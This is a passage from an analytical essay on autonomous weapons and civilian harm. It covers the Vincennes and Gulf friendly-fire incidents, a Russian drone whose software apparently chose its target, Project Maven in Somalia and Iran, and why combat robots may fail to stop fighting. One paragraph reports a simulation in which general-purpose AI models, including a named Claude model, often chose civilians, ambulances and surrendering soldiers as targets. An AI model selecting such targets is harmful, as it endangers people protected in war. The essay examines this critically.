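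The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide after the first report of a possible threat. When his crew's radio warnings went unanswered, he ordered them to fire. People made both the identification and the decision to shoot, even though the machine's data contradicted that identification. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. Keeping a person in charge of the launch did not save the passengers, because the crew was also affected by the fear of missing a threat.

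The Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, mistook a returning American jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also misidentified a second jet, fired at both and hit one. The captain decided to fire, and the Navy's investigation called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

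### The Gulf in 2026

The American war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 included one officially acknowledged case of friendly fire and one disputed explosion over homes. On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region. All six crew members ejected and survived.

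*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who suspect a Kuwaiti fighter jet, not the missile battery that "air defences" might suggest. If they are right, a pilot probably made the decision to fire. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots have claimed on state television that their raid caused the confusion. Nobody seems to have verified that claim, and the investigators do not appear to have published a finding.

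Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people, including a two-month-old baby, and damaged about 60 homes. The US military blamed an Iranian drone and denied that a Patriot had failed. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded from a video and the damage that a Patriot interceptor, probably from an American battery, had exploded above the houses. They calculated that it was at an altitude of about 240 metres when it left the camera's view, shortly before the flash. The damage covered several streets, but there was no crater, and fragments had struck a house 120 metres farther along the interceptor's path.

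Bahrain's government has since acknowledged that a Patriot was involved. It says the interception stopped a drone and saved lives, according to Reuters' *Bahrain cites air defense role in March 9 Iranian drone incident* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, grades the incident as contested.

Lewis and colleagues consider it most plausible that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and that the second misfired. If so, the harm came from a malfunction, not from mistaking a home for a threat. Trying to avoid a miss could still have contributed, because firing a second interceptor raises the chance of hitting the target but also adds another missile that could fail and fall on the people below. The researchers would call the shot irresponsible if the battery was instead aiming at a drone or a false radar signal low over the houses. Neither government seems to have said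 whether the battery fired automatically or a person approved the launch.

On 1 March, in the same war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting on the Army's investigation. A lower firing threshold would not have saved those soldiers, because the defences never detected the drone. It would only have made crews quicker to shoot at whatever they did detect, which could have included the American jets flying over Kuwait the next morning.

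### Whose life comes first

An engineer can't find the right values of L_b and L_m by measurement. The best-known dispute about them began with *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), by the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin. They argued that a state owes most to its own civilians, then to other civilians under its effective control, then to its soldiers, and then to uninvolved civilians in places it does not control. In their view, a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life for people among whom terrorists have chosen to live and fight.

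Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009 that this ranking weakens the distinction between fighters and civilians, and that this distinction limits how destructive wars become. They held that soldiers should take the same care around foreign civilians as around their own, and should accept some extra risk to do so. They imagined that Hezbollah had captured a kibbutz in northern Israel, and argued that the army would owe the civilians there the same care whether they were Israelis, foreign volunteers or villagers from Lebanon.

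If the master is a soldier, Kasher and Yadlin's ranking makes L_m larger than L_b for a villager abroad, so the threshold falls below 50%. For one of the state's own civilians, L_b is larger and the threshold rises above 50%. Kasher and Yadlin rank these lives but give no ratio, so their argument does not justify counting the soldier twenty times as much. They also require soldiers to limit harm to bystanders. Margalit and Walzer's principle requires the same L_b for the villager and the state's own civilian. If the state's own civilians also rank above its soldiers, as Kasher and Yadlin hold, then L_b is larger than L_m for every civilian. If L_b were twice L_m, the robot would need to be 67% sure before firing.

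Margalit and Walzer ask soldiers to accept danger for the sake of strangers, which is a lot to ask of a conscript. A robot, however, does not need to shoot early to save its own life, because its makers can value it at its replacement cost. They can have it walk towards the running man, or stand in his way, while it takes a second look. Its master still bears some of the risk.

If the master is a civilian, such as a politician, neither argument supports valuing the master's life above a passer-by's, though an owner who buys a bodyguard may well want that. Many philosophers also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, which would push the threshold above 50% even if both lives count equally. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule,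 but a robot that fires at a 4.8% chance of a threat would shoot people it rates as 95% likely to be harmless.

### When automatic protection makes sense

Automatic protection is easiest to justify on a ship under missile attack. A missile travelling at 700 metres per second covers the last five kilometres in about seven seconds, which leaves a sailor very little time to decide, and even less if several missiles arrive together. The missile is also unmanned, so shooting it down kills nobody aboard. L_b then matters only if the system has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, or if the interceptor or its debris falls on people.

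CNA suggests starting with settings where armies rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them, and it lists air defence as one. That description fits air defence well enough on the open sea, but less well in the Gulf, where Iran Air 655 was on a scheduled flight and the interceptor in Bahrain passed over a residential neighbourhood.

The need for speed is a reason to let a bodyguard robot fire without a person's approval, but only against some attackers. The robot could shoot down a small drone diving at its master, and waiting for approval might take too long. But a rifle bullet crosses 100 metres in about an eighth of a second, and no rifle-carrying robot can stop it. To protect its master from a gunman, the robot has to act before the gunman fires, based on how he moves and what he seems to be holding. Faster reactions let the robot shoot sooner, but they do not make that evidence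 more reliable.

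## What has happened to civilians so far, and would soldiers have done better?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. This is probably the best-documented case of an attack drone killing civilians after software, not a pilot, had chosen its target, though much of the evidence comes from one side of the war. Soldiers have killed far more civilians by mistake, but they have also carried out far more attacks, so death tolls can't show whether soldiers or machines are more likely to kill civilians by mistake in a given attack.

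### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for the New York Times, Kramer (2026) writes that operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, onboard software picked the exact object to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached the tanks. According to the Russian news site The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin (41), Roman Karpii (48) and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away.

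Ukrainian investigators worked this out from wreckage and from how the drones flew. About six came in together, and none was sending radio signals. Molniyas that had struck the city carried video cameras but had no antennas for an operator to steer them. They contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which let the drone follow landmarks. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

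Some of this evidence would also fit a simpler drone. The missing antenna and radio silence rule out a pilot on a radio link, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The terrain pictures could have been used only for navigation. The computer doesn't prove that software chose the target, since Ukrainian intelligence has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The main evidence for that claim is therefore the code, which only Ukrainian officials and experts seem to have described in public.

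New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings, *NYT* (2026), notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told the Times that the three deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

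Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the drone is hard to classify under the US directive. If the Russian operators intended it to hit the tanks at that particular station, it was arguably semi-autonomous, like the drone ordered to hit "that column". If they sent it there to hit whatever it recognised, it was autonomous.

A human pilot might have steered round the building, but he would then have hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing these drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The software's failure determined where the drone exploded, but people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, which affects whether the deaths count as accidental.

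### Bakhmut and Libya

Two other well-known reports concern fighters, and the evidence for both is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist article about a test near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. The source is the drones' manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in presenting the test as a success because he wants Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack.

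Even if he is telling the truth, the test doesn't show whether drones can tell soldiers from civilians, because these drones had orders to destroy everything. A farmer who had stayed behind to feed his animals would have been a target too.

The Libyan case comes from a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on fighting the year before. The panel described how armed drones and loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said the Kargu-2's makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, though many newspapers took this for the first killing by an autonomous drone. It also did not separate the casualties by type of aircraft. The manufacturer says that an operator has to approve each attack. An operator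 can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, so investigators could not tell from its wreckage which mode it was in.

### How often soldiers attack the wrong people

There is much more evidence about human mistakes. CNA analysed American operations in Afghanistan and found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused were due to misidentification, meaning that soldiers aimed at civilians because they mistook them for fighters. Many people had previously assumed that civilians mostly died because they were near a legitimate target.

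Those misidentified included the girls with sickles, described earlier, and a farmer whom American snipers shot in February 2010, a few minutes after a firefight. The snipers had seen him in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon, and he was still holding it when he climbed out. Afghan policemen standing with the snipers recognised him too late.

Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, haste played a smaller part. The crew of a Predator drone watched two cars, and later a pickup, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly going to attack. Analysts at another site told the crew that children were in the vehicles. The troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, never learned of this, and helicopters fired missiles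 and rockets at the vehicles. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in the bright colours that Afghan women wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy, even though armies mark their vehicles to prevent it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%. Near Basra, two American pilots noticed something orange on a column of vehicles. They thought it might be a panel identifying friendly forces and asked their controller, who told them no friendly troops were nearby. They concluded that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier and wounding four others.

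CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not protect civilians by itself. It argues for making the difficult decisions earlier, at a calmer moment. NATO forces in Afghanistan began doing this in 2009, after an attack in Bala Balouk that killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. They studied normal daily life in a place before operating there, and they put snipers in position early so that they would need fewer bombs. Civilian casualties from NATO attacks fell, and neither the missions nor the troops' safety appeared to suffer. An army could prepare for a robot's mission in the same way, by deciding in advance where it may search and what it may attack.

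Even software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented only about half of the casualties. People standing near real fighters would still have been hit. Real software would have prevented fewer, because it would also have made mistakes. The farmer was holding an object that looked like a weapon, which is the kind of evidence a target profile relies on. In Uruzgan, a machine could have passed on the analysts' warning unchanged. But the pilots stopped firing because of the colour of people's clothes, and a robot would have continued unless a designer had thought of that beforehand.

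The figure is also a share of casualties, not an error rate, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers looked at a civilian and rightly held fire. If they looked at 100,000 civilians and mistakenly attacked 50, their error rate would be 0.05%, and the imaginary bodyguard, with its 1% error rate, would have marked 1,000 people. If they looked at only 1,000 civilians and mistakenly attacked 50, their error rate would be 5%, and the bodyguard would look like an improvement.

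### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite pictures. People decide whether to attack what it finds, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it offers a partial test of whether machine recognition makes attacks more careful.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, examined what happened after the software reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. It compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' tracking of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The Intercept also published the study, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its numbers. The last row of the table divides the minimum number of deaths by the number of strikes.

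| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to more strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. Maven's aims included finding more targets and attacking them faster, so the software may have contributed to the deaths from additional strikes even if it made no recognition errors.

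But American policy changed at about the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes too. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the toll of each, with or without Maven. The new rules took effect roughly eight months before the software arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules.

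Chance may also explain part of the change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide between the two rates would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The count of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived tally, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces admitted five. The study's two periods alone add up to at least 104, more than the tally's minimum, so Airwars has presumably added cases or changed how it counts them.

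One strike from the "after" period shows how little we can learn about the software from the totals. On 1 April 2018 an American special operations team in Somalia watched a pickup on live video and noted each time an "adult male" got in or out. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the team mistook Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, for one adult man. The strike killed both. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged the deaths and found that the team had followed standard procedures. Nobody outside the military can tell whether Maven had any part in the strike, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software.

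The software's role is clearer in a 2019 attack in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat, who was in the vehicle, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people mistook it for a threat. Without the software, they might never have noticed it.

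Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is much easier to defend than the suggestion that it increased harm. Palantir, which makes the current version of Maven, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but secrecy makes that claim just as hard to test.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). This was a human-directed attack, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen.

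American responsibility is fairly well established. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an inquiry, still under way at the time, had found the United States responsible. Senior officials have also said the military used Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

It is not publicly known whether Maven put this school on a target list. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that the software's recommendations contributed to the attack. But a computer wrote that entry in the OECD's incident database, and the reason it gives is the general use of AI in the campaign, which does not show that AI contributed to this particular strike.

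A simpler explanation is that somebody relied on old information. The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analysed satellite pictures and found that the school building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them at some point between 2013 and 2016. A planner working without AI could have made this mistake by using a ten-year-old map, and so could software.

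Speed may have made the error harder to catch. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the opening day (Vision of Humanity, 2026), or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets well in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

The American start-up Vals AI later used Minab in a simulation. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a Russian-language news report, says that leading American and Chinese AI models had to choose targets from drone and satellite pictures and often chose civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 picked the Minab school in 70% of runs. These are general-purpose models, not military targeting software. The test is a good reason not to give such models weapons, but it can't show that they are worse than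 people. The report mentions no human planners who worked from the same pictures, and people attacked the school in the real war.

### The case that machines could do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that robots could one day behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before it fires. It has no fear or desire for revenge. It can also avoid the mistake of the *Vincennes* crew, who saw what they expected to see. Arkin presented this as a research goal and did not claim that existing robots had achieved it.

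Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report on human error, makes a more cautious version of the argument. He suggests that if autonomous weapons turn out to attack the wrong people less often than other weapons, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood goes further and argues that it would be illegal to bomb the enemy headquarters in his example. The law obliges attackers to choose the feasible method that harms civilians least, and even a drone that mistakes mops for rifles would kill fewer civilians there than a bomb. He adds that a drone without limits on where and how long it may operate could be a grave danger over a large area, and that commanders need to be able to predict roughly what it will do.

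But his example compares a drone with a bomb, and bombs can't recognise anybody. Some experts in Kramer's article make a similar comparison when they argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell can't detect what it will hit. Soldiers who entered the headquarters on foot would probably recognise a mop and might kill fewer civilians than the drone, but some of the soldiers might die. So a machine can be better at sparing civilians than the weapon an army would otherwise use, but still worse than a soldier.

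A lower toll per attack can also lead to more attacks. If the drone kills four civilians where the bomb would have killed ten, attacking two and a half times as often cancels out the gain. Such an increase is plausible because a small drone is cheap and puts no pilot at risk. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 within two years, although nobody knows how much of that was due to software.

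More accurate weapons protect civilians only if the people who launch them want to. For example, a better version of the Molniya would have reached the propane tanks.

CNA itself warns against judging a machine by whether it follows the rules. It cites an early study that found self-driving cars five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. The cars obeyed traffic laws but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. The study predates 2018 and is not a guide to today's cars, but a robot could similarly obey the law of war fully and still hurt more people than a wary soldier would.

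### The comparison that would settle it

CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and non-autonomous weapons attack people or objects by mistake. For the comparison to be informative, both would need to carry out similar missions in similar places, against similar enemies and under the same rules for opening fire. Researchers would need to know how many civilians each encountered and left alone, and how many each attacked. They would also need the total number of attacks, because a weapon with a lower error rate could still make more mistakes if it was used far more often.

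Researchers would also need data from many engagements. If soldiers harmed a civilian in 2% of engagements and robots in 1%, researchers would have to study about 2,300 engagements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The public evidence on autonomous drones consists of three incidents, and in each one, what the software did is disputed or unconfirmed.

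Armies may know more than they publish, but they do not always keep the records needed for a comparison. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and that Central Command, despite its officer's earlier statement, later said it "did not know" whether Maven had been used. The military conceded in late 2024 that the attack had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

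Even less information is now available for Somalia. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

Laboratory tests can provide some of the missing evidence. In one set of trials, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. But Maven's software has changed since its early versions, and recognising an object is only one step in deciding whether to attack.

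A better test would be to run targeting software, unconnected to any weapon, on recordings of past operations. Investigators already know that the figure in the Afghan ditch was a farmer and that there were children in the cars in Uruzgan. They could check whether the software would have attacked these civilians, and whether it would have attacked people whom soldiers rightly left alone. The military holds the recordings, and when The Intercept investigated the deaths of Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter, American officials declined to release the video.

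## What can leave a combat robot unable to stop fighting?

A combat robot may be unable to stop fighting, unlike the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan, who stopped once they saw whom they were shooting at. An order to stop may reach the robot too late or not at all, or a part may break. Its makers may also have given it an order that never ends, or sensors that can't detect a surrender.

### No order can reach it

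Some weapons have no receiver, so their crews cannot control them after launch. Scharre classes the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, as fully autonomous, meaning that nobody can correct it in flight. The philosopher Sparrow writes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that heavy torpedoes can run for thirty or forty minutes before they hit. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo without a link is on its way, the crew that fired it cannot stop it. The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia also had no antenna for receiving an operator's commands.

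Other weapons have a receiver that the enemy can jam by drowning the operator's signal in radio noise. Depending on how their makers programmed them, some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit exploits the drones that turn back by switching its jammer on and off, which makes them go back and forth until they run out of fuel. His unit also poses as the operator and sends drones false commands.

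Jamming makes every safe response to a lost link a weakness. A drone that turns back when it loses the link is less dangerous to civilians, but the enemy can stop it by switching on a jammer. An order to break off an attack is also sent by radio, so an enemy who can fake commands might fake that one. Secret codes can prevent the fake, but they don't prevent him from jamming the real order. The surest way to get past a jammer is to build a drone that doesn't need the link, and such a drone may not be able to receive a recall.

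Drones in Ukraine have moved some way towards working without an operator. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew them by hand in June 2026, but that neural networks could recognise objects and steer the last stretch. Russia has since fitted its long-range Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, with stored pictures of the terrain, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* (Murdoch, 2026) reported. These drones depend less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to the target area, and the drone then searches by itself if contact breaks. He doesn't expect operators to disappear soon, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

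Jamming can also move the harm instead of preventing it. Two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Shaheds that rely on satellite or radio guidance, but autonomous ones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, December 2026) reports that drones that lose their target now strike wherever they happen to be. Both reports rely on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser who follows Russian drones closely but speaks for one side.

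### No time remains

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second, so it crosses its last 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. In that time the video has to reach the operator, who has to see that something is wrong and react, and then the command has to travel back and the drone has to turn away. If the two radio trips take 0.3 seconds and the operator takes one second, the drone has half a second, or 14 metres, left to turn. One second is optimistic for noticing that a figure beside a truck is a child. An operator who needs three seconds in all has to begin while the drone is more than 83 metres away.

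A bodyguard with a rifle can fire again and again, so a slow reaction costs more. Scharre calls the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it its damage potential. It grows with the time between failure and correction, the speed of the engagements, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach. For the number of shots, a simple version is

shots before correction = the smaller of (rate of fire × delay) and (rounds in the magazine).

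A robot that fires once a second will fire eight shots if its supervisor needs eight seconds to understand what is happening and stop it. If the link to the supervisor is down for half a minute, the robot empties a 30-round magazine. Fifty robots with the same fault and the same eight-second delay fire 400 shots. Scharre adds that a supervisor may learn of a failure only after the weapon has attacked somebody, so the stop button can limit the harm but not prevent it.

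### A fault keeps it firing: the gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with twin 35 mm barrels killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen others during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to parliament four days later, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung to the left and fired along the line.

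Accounts of how long the gun fired differ widely. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that an officer had tried to stop the gun, but that it fired hundreds of shells and emptied both of its 250-round magazines. Lekota said one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second, far more than a cannon of this size can fire. A later version of his account, in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), gives eight shells in two seconds. If that is right, the gun stopped before anyone could have reached it.

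Software was the first suspected cause. The gun was reportedly not designed for fully automatic control, and its manufacturer was not involved in the upgrades, according to Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007). MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quoted a suspicion that the army had taken shortcuts in approving those upgrades because its funding came one year at a time. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, disagreed, saying it was "not a robot gone out of control". He thought a jammed shell might have gone off, ignited the other ammunition and spun the turret.

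Engelbrecht reported that a military board and the police agreed in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Both inquiries ruled out software and negligence. Lekota said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Army Technology reported that an inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

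A pin can break without anyone being careless, but somebody may still have been negligent in leaving out a part that would have made the break harmless. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. He believed the gun was missing its end-stops, which would have kept it from turning beyond a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The soldiers' union had already demanded that the army withdraw similar guns until independent experts had checked them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

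By Lekota's account, the crews had set all eight guns to manual, aimed them and clamped the barrels, so no software was choosing targets. Lohatla is therefore a better example of why a stop command may not be enough than of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong people. The command works only if the motors and the trigger still respond to it. A bodyguard robot with a broken part in its arm or firing mechanism could be just as hard to stop, however good its software.

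### "Eliminate enemies" has no end

A combat robot with no faults and a working radio can still have no reason to stop fighting if its order has no clear end point. A soldier told to clear a building can report when it is clear. An order to "eliminate enemies" is more like a thermostat setting, which turns on the heating whenever the room is cold. The order is complete only when nothing matches the robot's target profile, and false positives keep adding matches.

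In the earlier example, a town of 10,000 people includes 100 fighters, and the software marks 95% of fighters and 1% of civilians. In this version, the robot kills everyone it marks and then checks everyone who is left, and each check is independent of the one before.

| Round | Fighters marked | Civilians marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 99 |
| 2 | about 5 | 98 |
| 3 | probably none | 97 |
| 4 | none | 96 |

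After two rounds, hardly any fighters are left, but the robot still identifies nearly a hundred people as enemies each time it looks. If it kept attacking, half the town's civilians would be dead after 69 rounds.

In reality, the looks would not be independent. If the software misreads the same people every time, the second round adds few new targets, unless someone has since picked up a tool, such as a rake, that it mistakes for a weapon. The townspeople would also hide, flee or shoot back, and anyone who picked up a rifle to do so would correctly match the target profile. The robot would eventually run out of ammunition or power, but none of these ways for the fight to end depends on whether any enemies are left.

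A designer might add a rule that the robot should stop fighting after a set period without detecting an enemy, but false detections can keep it fighting. If 200 civilians walk past each hour and the software wrongly marks 1% of them as enemies, the chance of an hour without a false detection is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of a full day without one is practically nil. An order to protect the robot's master also has no end while the master lives.

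### Two bodyguards facing each other

An order to protect can keep a fight going when both sides have a robot that follows it. In a hypothetical case, robots A and B each guard a master, and the masters meet in a street. Each robot fires in any given second if the other fired in either of the previous two, a rule that sounds purely defensive.

As long as neither fires, both hold. Then a fault makes A fire a single shot.

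- In the next second, B fires back, and A holds because B had not fired before.
- One second later, B fires again because A's stray shot is still within its two-second window, and A fires because B has just fired.
- From then on, both fire every second.

The fault lasted only an instant, and each robot's log would record its continued fire as defensive. The exchange would end if one robot held fire for four seconds, but the other would keep shooting at it and its master for the first two. A robot ordered to protect its master therefore has no reason to hold fire.

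It may not take a stray shot to start a fight. With its master's life weighted at twenty to one, the robot fired because a running man had a long dark object in his hand. If robot B raises its rifle only as a precaution, and robot A applies the same weighting, A fires.

Real robots would miss, break or run out of ammunition, and one master might run away. Frightened soldiers can also keep shooting because the other side does, but their officers can sometimes call each other and agree to stop. UNIDIR lists unplanned interactions between machines, which it calls "flash war", as a possible cause of failure. It also warns that operators of complex systems may fail to notice a feedback loop because they can only infer it. For example, if two supervisors could each see only through their own robot's camera, each would see the other robot shooting.

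### A person gives up

Sparrow points out that the option to surrender benefits soldiers on both sides, because troops who would otherwise fight to the death can stop. He assumes that a machine can tell military targets from civilian ones, then asks whether it can also tell when a target has surrendered, and gives two reasons for doubt.

One cause is that the robot can fail to recognise a surrender. Sparrow suggests that software might identify a soldier by looking for a body-sized patch of heat within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. It is harder to detect that the same man has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. If he lays his rifle at his feet, he still fits the description of a soldier because the rifle is within half a metre of him.

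A robot may also fail to recognise surrender because the signs depend on context, differing between countries and between kinds of unit. To surrender, a tank crew turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out on top, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Sparrow therefore thinks recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that overlooking it would be unreasonable. People have evolved to read one another's intentions, but Sparrow expected this to be very difficult to achieve in machines, possibly for decades.

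Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law doesn't require anyone to read minds. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so people who surrender must show that intention, for example with raised hands, a white flag or words. They usually also do something that makes them harmless, such as laying down their arms. Wood adds that some existing weapons can recognise signals of surrender.

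That is a good answer for a man standing in the open with his hands up, and Sparrow's forecast now looks too pessimistic for that case. The answer is less convincing where there is no agreed signal. Wood says an aircraft can surrender by waggling its wings, but Sparrow says there is no widely accepted way for aircraft to surrender to one another. The answer also doesn't help the man by the road if he shouts in a language that the robot's software doesn't process.

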